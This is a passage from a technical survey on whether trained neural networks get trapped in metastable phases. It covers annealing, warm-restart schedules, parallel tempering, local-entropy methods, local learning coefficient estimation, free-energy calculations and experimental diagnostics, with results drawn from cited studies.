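where E is slightly more than the height of the main barrier, and η is how far above the minimum loss a point can be while still leading downhill to the best solution. With E = 1, η = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, annealing takes about 10⁶⁰ time units, one noisy search about 10¹², and three searches about 30,000.

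These estimates don't show how the required computation grows with the number of weights, d. For samples drawn at one fixed temperature, the gap between the best of N samples and the minimum shrinks as N^(−2/d). Taking a hundred samples instead of one therefore shrinks the gap a hundredfold with two weights, but by less than 1% with a thousand. Kontoyiannis and Meyn tested their method on standard mathematical functions, not on neural networks.

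### Learning-rate schedules and warm restarts

Lowering the learning rate or increasing the batch size resembles annealing because either change reduces the noise in SGD. Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues (2023) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics in discrete optimization* that an SGD-like algorithm closely follows the random search used in annealing, at a temperature that depends on the batch size. But they studied discrete problems, and Dong found no ordinary training setting that acts as a true temperature in experiments on small transformers.

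In *BrachistoneLR*, Roni, Chowdhury and Nimi (2026) compared six learning-rate schedules in 72 image-classification runs of 10 epochs each. On CIFAR-10, smooth decay raised average accuracy by up to 2.5 points over a constant learning rate. Each configuration had only one random seed, and the experiment didn't look for different phases. A simpler explanation for the gain is that noise keeps the weights fluctuating around a minimum and a lower learning rate lets them settle. The weights don't have to cross a barrier to settle, and lowering the learning rate adds no training time.

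Warm restarts raise the learning rate again, which should in principle let a trapped network out. Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, set the learning rate to

η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)·(1 + cos(π·T_cur/T_i))

where T_cur is the number of epochs since the last restart and T_i is the length of the current cycle. The rate falls smoothly from η_max to η_min, then jumps back to η_max while the weights stay as they are. Their stated aim was good performance at any stopping time, not escape from local minima.

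With learning-rate restarts, a large image-recognition network reached about 4% error on CIFAR-10 in between a quarter and half as many epochs as with the usual schedule. Over 200 epochs, however, a single cosine decay without restarts ended at 3.86% error, compared with 4.03% for a schedule that restarted after 10, 30, 70 and 150 epochs. On CIFAR-100, the schedule with restarts did slightly better, with 19.58% error compared with 19.98%.

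Averaging produced a larger gain. Loshchilov and Hutter saved the network at epochs 30, 70 and 150, just before restarts, and averaged the three sets of predictions. This lowered the error from 4.03% to 3.51% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.57% to 17.75% on CIFAR-100, about as much as averaging three separate runs. Averaging helps only if the networks differ, so the restarts must have moved the weights, but the gain doesn't require any single network to be in a better phase.

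Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*, looked for barriers directly by training VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with restarts and measuring the training loss along straight lines between saved networks. The loss rose well above both ends on the lines from the epoch 30 and epoch 70 networks to the epoch 150 network. Ordinary SGD showed no such rise. But a curved path of low loss also connected the networks, and those from epochs 70 and 150 didn't appear to lie in different valleys. The region between these two had a higher training loss but a lower validation loss, which again suggests that the gain comes from averaging.

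More recent evidence doesn't settle the question. In *Systematic Evaluation of Learning Rate Scheduling Strategies Across Heterogeneous Architectures*, Mateen, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) trained 3,938 variants of 30 image networks for five epochs each. Warm restarts had the highest average accuracy, 55.20%, against 54.55% for plain cosine decay, but Mateen and colleagues warn against ranking schedules on such small differences. The comparison is also a weak test of restarts, because one of the two restart settings used a five-epoch cycle and would have restarted only after training ended. Two of the three plain cosine settings had cycles of 10 and 20 epochs, so their learning rate never came near its minimum.

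### Parallel tempering and cyclical sampling

Parallel tempering runs several samplers of the tempered posterior, each at a different inverse temperature β, and sometimes swaps their weights. Write E for n·L_n(w). The rule in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), written for this case, accepts a swap between samplers 1 and 2 with probability

min(1, e^((β₁ − β₂)(E₁ − E₂)))

Suppose the cold sampler has β₁ = 1 and E₁ = 70, and the hot one has β₂ = 0.5. If the hot sampler is at E₂ = 74, the swap probability is e^(−2), or about 14%. If it is at 90, the probability is about 0.005%. If it has found a better phase at 60, the swap always goes ahead, and the cold sampler gets the better weights without crossing the barrier itself. The swaps preserve detailed balance, so the cold sampler's long-run distribution is still the exact posterior, with the correct share for each phase. *Parallel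 Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026) illustrates how swaps help a sampler cross the gap between two peaks of a distribution.

The number of samplers grows with the complexity of the network. Near a solution with LLC λ, a sampler at β has an average E about λ/β above the minimum. For two neighbouring samplers at these averages, the exponent in the swap rule is

−λ·(β₁ − β₂)²/(β₁β₂)

To keep the average log acceptance ratio for swaps near −1, neighbouring temperatures can differ by a factor of only about 1 + 1/√λ. Covering a tenfold range of temperature then takes about 2.3·√λ samplers, each with a full copy of the network. That is 23 samplers for λ = 100 and 2,300 for λ = 1 million.

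Parallel tempering is practical for very small networks. In the polygon experiments, the posterior sampler moved between phases at 1,000 examples but got stuck at 4,000. A sampler at β = 0.25 on 4,000 examples would behave much like the one that moved freely at 1,000. With an LLC of about 8.5, roughly six samplers would cover the range from β = 0.25 to β = 1, and they could show which phase the posterior prefers at 4,000 examples. Parallel tempering helps less with entropic barriers, because a higher temperature makes it easier to cross regions of high loss but not necessarily to find a rare path out.

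Cyclical stochastic-gradient sampling, which Ruqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs only one copy of the network. Its learning rate follows the same cosine cycles as warm restarts. The weights move to a new region while the rate is high, and once it is low, the sampler adds Gaussian noise to each step and collects samples around the current solution.

In cycles of practical length, the number of samples from each phase reflects how often the cycles end there. Suppose phase B has 20 times the posterior mass of phase A, but nine out of ten cycles end in A. Then 90% of the samples come from A, when the correct share is about 5%. Averaging predictions over these samples can still improve accuracy, for the same reason as with the saved networks of Loshchilov and Hutter, so better accuracy is not evidence that the sampler found the Bayes-favoured phase.

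### Searching for dense regions

Another approach is to look for places where good solutions are plentiful, even if some isolated solution has an equally low loss. The local entropy of w measures this:

S(w) = log ∫ e^(−nL_n(w′) − (γ/2)·|w − w′|²) dw′

The integral adds up the likelihood of all weights w′ near w, in a neighbourhood whose radius in each direction is about 1/√γ. Local entropy in this form doesn't fully avoid the dependence of flatness on how the weights are scaled, because rescaling also changes the distance |w − w′|, although Huang and Deng present it as a way around that dependence.

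Entropy-SGD, which Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains a network to increase S. In the integral, only the distance term contains w, so differentiating gives

∇S(w) = −γ·(w − ⟨w′⟩)

where ⟨w′⟩ is the average of w′ over the distribution inside the integral. The update is therefore

w ← w − η·γ·(w − ⟨w′⟩)

An inner loop estimates the average by starting at w, taking noisy gradient steps on n·L_n(w′) + (γ/2)·|w − w′|², and averaging the weights it visits. With 20 inner steps, one update requires 20 gradients, so a fair comparison with SGD has to count gradients rather than updates.

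Entropy-SGD can remove a barrier by smoothing it. Two equally good, narrow valleys produce a single peak of S when they are less than 2/√γ apart, however high the ridge between them. The peak lies on the ridge, where the loss is high, so γ has to grow during training to bring w down into one of the valleys. Entropy-SGD also averages weights at every update, which can improve test accuracy without any escape. An experimenter could separate the two effects by comparing Entropy-SGD with SGD that averages its weights and uses the same number of gradients.

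Replicated SGD has a similar goal. It trains y copies of the network, each on its own batches, and pulls each copy towards the average of all of them. If the same distance term ties each copy to a common centre w, integrating over one copy gives e^(S(w)), and integrating over all y copies gives e^(y·S(w)). The distribution of the centre therefore weights each region by its posterior mass raised to the power y.

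Replicated SGD can reverse the posterior's preference. Suppose there are a million isolated solutions with one unit of posterior mass each and one dense region with 1,000 units. The dense region holds 0.1% of the posterior. With two copies its share is 50%, and with three it is 99.9%. Replicated SGD may therefore end outside the Bayes-favoured phase by design. With y copies, it takes y times as much computation as ordinary training, though the copies can run at the same time.

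### Why anyone would want the rare solutions

Carlo Baldassi and colleagues introduced local entropy in 2015 to explain a puzzle about the binary perceptron. Their perceptron has N weights and must reproduce random labels for αN random examples. According to the review in *Binary perceptron computational gap* (Stojnic, 2025), solutions exist up to α ≈ 0.833, but nearly all of them are thought to be isolated, with no other solution nearby. Researchers have proved this for a related model. A search that changes a few weights at a time should therefore almost never find a solution, yet good algorithms succeed up to α of about 0.75 to 0.77.

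Baldassi and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the algorithms find rare, dense clusters of solutions. Local entropy calculations suggest that these clusters break up when α is between 0.77 and 0.78, close to where the algorithms fail. Stojnic used a different calculation, a series of approximations. Its second step gives 0.833, the limit at which solutions stop existing, and a later step gives 0.7764. He takes 0.7764 to be the limit for fast algorithms, but his evidence for this is the numerical match and an analogy with another model.

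With a flat prior, the posterior gives every exact solution the same probability, so almost all of the probability lies on isolated solutions, which are the vast majority. An algorithm that finds a dense cluster succeeds because it avoids them. Dense clusters might also be useful when the data follow a real rule, because a solution in the middle of a cluster may behave somewhat like an average of its neighbours, and the posterior average predicts better than a single sample.

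### Where annealing fails

In *Limits and performances of algorithms based on simulated annealing*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) tested annealing on a problem with a known answer. They gave each of 100,000 nodes one of five colours at random, then connected pairs of nodes with different colours. The algorithm is given only the connections and has to recover the colours. The problem gets easier as the number of connections per node (the degree) increases.

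| Average degree | Do the data determine the hidden colouring, at least partly? | Belief propagation | Annealing | Annealing with two coupled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 13.23 | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 13.23 to 16 | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 16 to 18 | Yes | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Above 18 | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Belief propagation is a message-passing method that uses knowledge of how the problem was generated. The range from 13.23 to 16 is a hard phase. Between 16 and 18, belief propagation solves the problem quickly but annealing fails.

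The outcome depends on which of two temperatures the search reaches first as it cools. At one, the disordered state becomes unstable towards the hidden colouring. At the other, many glassy states appear, which are local minima unrelated to the hidden colouring. Above a degree of about 18, the search reaches the instability first and goes to the hidden colouring. Below 18, it falls into a glassy state first, and the time needed to leave grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Slower cooling doesn't help because it doesn't change the order of the two temperatures.

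Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi then annealed several copies together, with a small reward for nodes that had the same colour in different copies. At a degree of 17, two coupled copies found the hidden colouring in nine of ten samples, and single copies found it in none. Coupling favours the hidden colouring because it has a larger cluster of solutions around it than any single glassy state. In this problem the hidden colouring also holds most of the posterior above a degree of 13.23, so coupling leads to the Bayes-favoured phase. The single copies ended with no overlap with the hidden colouring, so the gain comes from reaching a different phase rather than from averaging. Coupling two copies takes twice the computation, and using more copies didn't lower the threshold further.

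Small tests can hide the problem. At a degree of 17, ordinary annealing always succeeded with 1,000 or 10,000 nodes and always failed with 100,000.

The limit of annealing can also depend on how its running time scales with problem size. Angelini, Avila-González and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic thresholds in combinatorial optimization depend on the time scaling*, studied random 3-SAT, where the task is to set each of N variables to true or false so that many three-variable conditions all hold. Solutions exist up to about 4.267 conditions per variable. Annealing succeeded up to about 4.03 to 4.05 when it ran for a time proportional to N², and up to 4.11 when the time was proportional to N³. With the N³ schedule, doubling the number of variables multiplies the running time by eight instead of four, and the threshold is less than 2% higher. In 4-SAT, where each condition involves four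 variables, increasing the time from N³ to N⁴ gave no further gain.

Typical solutions of 3-SAT split into many separate clusters above 3.86 conditions per variable, so a search that samples all solutions evenly should get stuck there. Annealing gets past this point, and Angelini and colleagues conclude that it finds an unrepresentative subset of solutions, though nobody designed it to do so.

### Removing the trap

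Adding weights can remove a trap. Suppose a network has to learn the function ReLU(x) of a single number x, and its only hidden unit outputs ReLU(w·x). If w starts negative, the unit outputs zero for positive x and gets no gradient there. Negative examples push w up towards zero but never past it, so half of all random starts fail. If the network adds up the outputs of m such units, it fails only when all m weights start negative. With ten units, the chance is about one in 1,000. Extra neurons also reduced the data gradient descent needed in the phase-retrieval experiments. These gains come from escaping traps rather than from averaging, because the smaller networks never learned the pattern. The drawbacks are that each step takes more computation and, with standard scaling, a very wide network becomes lazy. The larger network is also a different model with its own posterior, so its Bayes-favoured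 phase may differ.

Smaller initial weights prevent lazy training but can delay a deep network near a saddle. Weight decay can end lazy training, but it can also hold a deep network's output at zero.

Short experiments can't measure the benefit of weight decay. In the five-epoch runs of Mateen and colleagues, accuracy averaged 52.29% without weight decay and 55.79% with a weight decay of 0.00001, the best setting. At their base learning rate, that setting would shrink the weights by only about 0.4% over the run, too little to free a trapped network. Mateen and colleagues note that the groups differed in size and that they ran no significance test, so the difference may reflect which networks were in each group.

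Training on easier examples first can also help. By the earlier rule of thumb, one-pass SGD needs about d² examples to learn y = z₁z₂z₃, or a million in 1,000 dimensions. If the first examples are labeled z₁, the next z₁z₂ and the last z₁z₂z₃, each stage adds one new direction and needs only about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, for a total of a few thousand. Someone has to know which part of the problem is easy, as with the Langevin sampler that received its three-way array gradually.

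Training on data in the wrong order can trap a network. Dong's language model, for example, failed to learn to continue repeated passages after training on too much plain text. Adding noise to the weights is a poor remedy in such models, because noise strong enough to have an effect can also destroy circuits that have already formed.

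## How can one tell whether a trained network is in a metastable phase?

To show that a network is in a metastable phase, an experimenter has to show that it is locally stable, that another phase has a lower free energy on the same data at the same temperature, and that the network would move to that phase given enough time. No single test establishes all three. High loss or poor accuracy on new data doesn't necessarily mean the network is trapped, because the data may not support a better solution.

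The comparison also needs a fixed prior, because a different prior can reverse the ranking of two phases. If training minimises the average loss plus a penalty of (ρ/2)·|w|², the matching prior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nρ), which is 0.1 for ρ = 0.001 and n = 10,000 training examples. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so it matches no fixed prior exactly and the experimenter has to choose one.

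### Training from both sides

The most direct test is to train the same network twice with the same data, loss and settings, once from random weights and once from inside the suspected better phase. The second starting point can come from copying a teacher's weights, as Barbier and colleagues did, or from training on extra data and then removing that data, as in the ungrokking experiments.

If both runs end in the same kind of solution, there is no sign of trapping. If they settle in different solutions, at least one run is outside the Bayes-favoured phase, and the training loss often shows which. Suppose the run from the better side ends with an average loss 0.01 lower on 10,000 examples. This lowers its free energy by 100 units, and the other solution would need an LLC about 11 lower to compensate.

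Sweeping a setting such as weight decay up and then down can reveal hysteresis, as in the three-layer linear networks. But a slow network lags behind the sweep and traces a loop even without a barrier. Repeating the sweep at a tenth of the speed helps to separate the two cases. A loop caused only by this lag closes as the sweep slows. With a barrier and no noise, the loop keeps a minimum width because the network switches only at the spinodals. With noise, this loop also narrows as the sweep slows, but much more gradually.

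The basic test requires two training runs, and a sweep requires perhaps twenty. The test's main limitation is that someone has to know, or guess, where the better phase is.

### Comparing the free energies of two solutions

When two solutions have nearly the same loss, their LLCs determine which one the posterior prefers at large n. The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced draws samples near a solution w* from the distribution

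p(w) ∝ e^(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

The second term acts as a spring of strength γ that holds the sampler near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*))

The average excess loss near a solution is about λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives an estimate of λ. In a quadratic bowl, each of the d directions contributes 1/(2nβ) to the excess loss, so the estimate is d/2. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n because Watanabe proved that this makes the estimate unbiased for large n.

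They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeats the step

w ← w − (ε/2)·[nβ·∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε

where L_m is the loss on a random batch and ε is the step size. Each step costs about as much as a step of SGD. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives a full set of values for small transformers. It uses eight chains of 4,000 steps, discards the first 2,500 steps of each, and sets nβ to 30, γ to 0.01 and ε to 0.00005. Estimating the LLC throughout one training run took about an hour on a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning.

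An nβ of 30 is far below the theoretical value of about 72,000 for a million examples. A low nβ makes sampling easier, but the sampler then measures the loss further from the solution.

The polygon network shows how estimation errors affect a comparison, because the true LLCs are known. Chen and colleagues ran ten chains of 10,000 steps at each solution, with 5,000 examples.

| Solution | Loss | True LLC | Estimated LLC | Standard deviation across chains |
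|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

At 1,000 examples, the 6-gon's complexity penalty is 9.1 units larger than the 5-gon's when calculated from the estimated LLCs, compared with a true difference of 10.4. The 6-gon's lower loss gives it an advantage of 20.6 units, so the calculation correctly puts it ahead by about 11. If the likelihood includes the factor of one half discussed earlier, the loss advantage is only 10.3 units. The 6-gon's estimated lead is then 1.1 units, which is within the sampling error of about 2.3, so whether it is preferred depends on the constants.

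The 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon have the same true LLC, but their estimated LLCs differ by 0.9. If their losses were equal, this error alone would produce false odds of about 400 to 1 between them.

Such errors matter more in large networks. With an LLC of 100,000 and a million examples, a 1% error changes the free energy by about 14,000 units, equivalent to a loss gap of 0.014. When two solutions are compared, errors common to both estimates cancel, so both estimates should use the same settings and the same loss. Elliott and colleagues used a single fixed loss function to estimate the LLCs of agents trained with different settings.

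Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Most runs reached zero training loss, but runs with lower learning rates or larger batches had higher estimated LLCs and lower test accuracy. If the estimates are right, the posterior has less mass around these solutions than around the simpler ones. This supports the claim that a better phase exists, but it doesn't show that a barrier separates the solutions.

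### How the estimator fails

Most problems with the estimate come from the step size. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the sampler diverges. Lau and colleagues recommend monitoring the acceptance probability, which is the chance that an exact sampler would have accepted each step, and keeping its average between 0.9 and 0.95. Smaller steps raise this probability because they have smaller errors, so the paper's advice to increase the step size when the probability falls below this range is backwards. They also recommend running the chain until its loss levels off, because the estimate can be far too low if the loss is still rising, even slowly.

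The spring can also bias the result. A direction with curvature h should contribute ½ to the estimate, but with the spring it contributes

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

With nβ = 30, a direction with curvature h = 0.01 contributes 97% of what it should to the estimate at γ = 0.01, 23% at γ = 1 and 3% at γ = 10. Lau and colleagues recommend γ from 1 to 10 for difficult cases, so a network with many gently curved directions could get a much lower estimate at those values than at γ = 0.01.

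In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which the exact LLC can be calculated. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes that gave the right average. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which rescales the step for each weight, worked over a wider range of step sizes and ranked solutions correctly more often.

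They then estimated the LLCs of single attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on ordinary text. When the step size was too large, the preconditioned sampler failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values with no warning.

The errors also depend on the kind of solution. In the linear networks, plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions and was accurate at more typical ones, while the preconditioned sampler overestimated it at the typical ones. Both errors exaggerate the advantage of the more degenerate solution. If this holds in other networks, a comparison would usually rank two solutions correctly but overstate the odds in favor of the more degenerate one. The test with typical solutions used networks of only about 10,000 weights, because the exact calculation takes too much computation for larger ones.

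No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge. The usual proofs assume that the gradient of the log posterior grows no faster than linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this is false for linear networks with two or more layers. They call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

The LLC estimate can also be insensitive to rare data. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, two SGLD chains with the same noise but different data distributions stay close together if the difference between the distributions barely changes the gradients near the solution. The LLC estimate is then nearly the same for both distributions. If a better phase differs from the current one mainly in how it handles rare inputs, the estimate may not reflect this, and the comparison has to rely on the loss.

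### Why local sampling misses distant phases

The estimator uses only the loss near w*. If two landscapes are identical around w* but one has a deeper valley far away, the estimate is the same for both. An LLC therefore helps to compare solutions already found, but it can't show that a network is in the Bayes-favoured phase.

Sampling without the spring would in principle cover every phase. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that this is much harder for large models because the sampler would have to find the best minima in a space with a huge number of dimensions. With a spring of intermediate strength, the experimenter has to choose how large a neighbourhood to include. *Almost Bayesian* notes that the learning coefficient of a region is the smallest local learning coefficient within it, so enlarging the neighbourhood can change the result abruptly.

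Chen and colleagues discarded the sampling chains that escaped to a lower loss. The estimate fails for these chains, but they are the useful ones for diagnosis because they have reached another phase or moved in a direction that leads downhill. Continuing them by gradient descent would show where they end up.

### Calculating free-energy differences

The LLC formula leaves out the constants that shifted the predicted crossing in the polygon network. Thermodynamic integration, a standard method in chemistry, includes them. It connects the posterior around w* to a Gaussian whose normalising constant is known, through a series of distributions

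p_t(w) ∝ e^(−t·(nL_n(w) − log φ(w)) − (1−t)·(κ/2)·|w − w*|²)

At t = 0 this is a Gaussian of stiffness κ, and at t = 1 it is the posterior. The free energy of the phase is

F(W) = −(d/2)·log(2π/κ) + ∫₀¹ ⟨nL_n(w) − log φ(w) − (κ/2)·|w − w*|²⟩_t dt

where ⟨ ⟩_t means an average over samples from p_t. The experimenter runs a sampler at perhaps 20 values of t, adds up the averages, repeats the calculation for the other solution, and subtracts.

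For one direction in which nL_n has curvature 1,000 and κ is 10, the average falls from 49.5 at t = 0 to 0.5 at t = 1, so most values of t should lie near zero. The method also requires the sampler to stay in the phase at t = 1. If it leaves, the barrier is too low to separate the two phases at that sample size.

Annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal introduced, starts many chains from the prior, raises t in small steps, and gives each chain a weight that corrects for moving too fast. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood, but rare chains can dominate it. If phase B holds 99.9% of the posterior but only one chain in 10,000 ends there, a run of 1,000 chains has a 90% chance of missing B entirely. When that happens, the estimated free energy is about 7 units too high, and the error can't be detected from the chain weights.

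With synthetic data, the experimenter can also run chains backwards from the teacher, whose weights are an exact posterior sample. On average the forward chains overestimate the free energy and the backward chains underestimate it, so a large gap between the two estimates suggests that the forward chains missed a phase.

Parallel tempering gives the difference directly, because the free-energy gap between two phases is the logarithm of the ratio of the time spent in each. With a gap of 10 units, however, the sampler almost never visits the less favoured phase. It is easier to count visits at an inverse temperature β where the phases are nearly balanced, and then use the rule

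d(F_B − F_A)/dβ = n·(average loss in B − average loss in A)

to integrate the gap up to β = 1.

These methods become impractical long before networks reach ordinary size. With an LLC of 100,000 and a million examples, the complexity penalty alone is about 1.4 million units. Detecting a difference of 5 units would require measuring each free energy to within a few parts per million.

### Timing many escapes

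The tests so far rank phases but don't show what keeps the network in its current phase. To find out, an experimenter can save a run's weights during its plateau, start perhaps 60 runs from that copy with different batch orders, and record when each one leaves the plateau.

If a network has to cross a barrier to leave its current phase, the waiting times across repeated training runs should be exponentially distributed, with a standard deviation equal to their mean. Slow drift should give a much smaller spread. With 60 exponential waits, the ratio of standard deviation to mean has a standard error of about 0.13, which is small enough to distinguish a barrier from steady drift but not from a mixture of the two. All the runs should start from the same copy of the network, because random initial weights can produce widely spread waits at a saddle even without a barrier.

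An experimenter can detect ageing by copying the network at different training steps and comparing how long the copies take to leave the metastable phase. If copies from step 10,000 take longer than copies from step 1,000, the obstacle to leaving grows with training, as in a glass. Dong's language models lost their ability to form induction heads in this way.

Changing the batch size tests whether noise drives the escape from a phase. Suppose the escape takes 1,000 steps at a batch size of 64, which is 10 steps times an exponential factor of 100. Under the Arrhenius law, doubling the batch size squares that factor, so the escape takes 100,000 steps. If the network were drifting out of the phase instead, the number of steps would hardly change. The slope of the log escape time against batch size doesn't reliably give the height of the barrier, however, because SGD's noise is not a true temperature.

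If none of N runs leaves the plateau within T steps and the waits are exponential, the mean wait is at least N·T/3 steps with 95% confidence, or 100,000 steps for 30 runs of 10,000 steps each. The number of training steps required is the plateau length times the number of runs, so the method is practical only for short plateaus or small networks. A long wait also doesn't show that the network would reach a better phase after leaving.

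### Searching for a low path

If a path of low loss joins two solutions, no energy barrier separates them. The simplest search measures the loss along the straight line between their weights, but this line can cross a region of high loss even when a curved path avoids it. In the model f = ab with target 1, the solutions (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) both have zero loss, while the midpoint between them has a loss of 2.05. Timur Garipov and colleagues proposed a method in 2018 for finding curved paths, in which gradient descent adjusts a bend in the path to minimise the average loss along it. For the two-weight model, the quadratic curve that bends towards the point (1.4, 0.1) keeps the loss below 0.01 throughout.

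The search can establish only an upper limit on the barrier. If it fails, there may be no low path, or the curve may have been too simple to follow one. Before searching, the experimenter should match the hidden units of the two networks, because two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. The loss should also include the weight penalty, which created the barrier in the three-layer linear network.

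Whether a rise in loss along a path is small depends on the temperature. For a posterior on 1,000 examples, a rise of 0.0001 is 0.1 times the temperature, and a sampler crosses it easily. For SGD at the effective temperature estimated earlier for the polygon network, about 1/58,000, the same rise is nearly 6 times the temperature, enough to slow a crossing several hundredfold. Even if the loss barely rises along a path, there may still be an entropic barrier.

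### Changing the size of the system

A sharp change in one small system doesn't establish a phase transition, because smooth changes can look abrupt. Physicists therefore study how the change behaves as the system grows. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, by Yuda Bi and colleagues, applies this method to modular addition, with the prime p as the system size and f, the fraction of the p² pairs in the training set, as the control parameter.

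Bi and colleagues trained two-layer transformers for up to 40,000 steps, with 50 random seeds at every setting. The first round covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten fractions. The second covered six primes up to 397 and 11 fractions between 0.36 and 0.46. Their order parameter m measures how concentrated the network's internal activity is. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the five strongest directions to the variance in all the others.

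They first checked that the change in m became sharper as p grew, which it did. They then calculated, across the seeds at each setting,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over seeds. Near a true transition, the curves of U against f for different sizes should cross at about the same point. Finally, they compared two formulas for the largest variance of m at each size. One keeps growing as a power of p, as at a transition, and the other levels off, as in a smooth change.

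| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction at which the curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Advantage of the power law (difference in AIC, a score for comparing fits) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

An AIC difference above 10 is strong evidence, so they reject a smooth change, but they leave open whether the transition is first-order. A strongly negative U suggests that it is. For example, U would be about −0.67 if m were large in a fifth of the seeds and zero in the rest. But the values of m across seeds formed a single peak at every setting they examined, whereas two coexisting phases should produce two peaks.

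The value of U is hard to interpret because it changes if a constant is added to m. Choosing the five strongest directions affects where m = 0 falls, and m is negative whenever they hold less than half the variance, although Bi and colleagues treat it as always positive. A bell curve centred on zero gives U = 0, the value they extrapolated in the first round. Using three directions instead of five led to the same conclusion, but using ten weakened it. They also rejected only one formula for a smooth change, over sizes that differ by less than a factor of eight.

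The time limit is a larger problem when looking for metastable phases. A network that would have generalised after 100,000 steps counts as not generalising, so the crossing may mark where the delay exceeds 40,000 steps rather than where the posterior's preference changes. In Varma and colleagues' experiments with p = 113, networks starting from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with only 16% of the pairs, but their networks and settings were different, so this is only a hint. Repeating the second round with runs ten times longer, and starting some from generalising weights, would show whether the boundary moves.

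The study is feasible but takes a lot of compute. Running 50 seeds at one setting took 2 to 4 hours on an A100 GPU, so the first round took roughly 260 to 520 hours for addition alone.

### From observations to a diagnosis

| Observation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Random and informed starts end in the same solution | No sign of trapping |
| The starts end apart, and the random start's solution has the lower free energy | Not trapped relative to the other solution |
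| The random start's solution has the higher free energy; training without noise never leaves it; waits are exponential and grow steeply with batch size | Metastable phase behind an energy barrier |
| The same free-energy ranking, with a low path between the solutions and long exponential waits | Metastable phase behind an entropic barrier, if the path has no steady downhill slope |
| The chance of leaving falls as training continues | Glass, or a network losing its ability to change |
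| The network leaves without noise after similar waits | Saddle or slow drift |
| The informed start stays in a better solution, and the time from random starts grows exponentially with size for every method | Probably a hard phase |

For networks with up to a few thousand weights and known candidate solutions, all of these tests are practical, including the free-energy calculations.

For transformers with up to about 100 million weights, training from both sides, LLC comparisons and path searches are feasible. Timing many escapes is practical when the plateau lasts thousands of steps, not millions. Full free-energy differences are infeasible to compute, so the phases have to be ranked by loss and estimated LLC, and the ranking is undecided if the difference in either is small.

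For the largest commercial models, training twice from different starting points costs too much, and even one repeat would give little information about the distribution of waiting times. Developers could still measure the loss between saved checkpoints, or continue training from a checkpoint on a different mixture of data to see whether a missing ability appears. They could also run the full tests on smaller models of the same design, but a trap in a small model may not exist in a large one. In Dong's experiments, larger models could still form induction heads at a stage when smaller ones had lost the ability.
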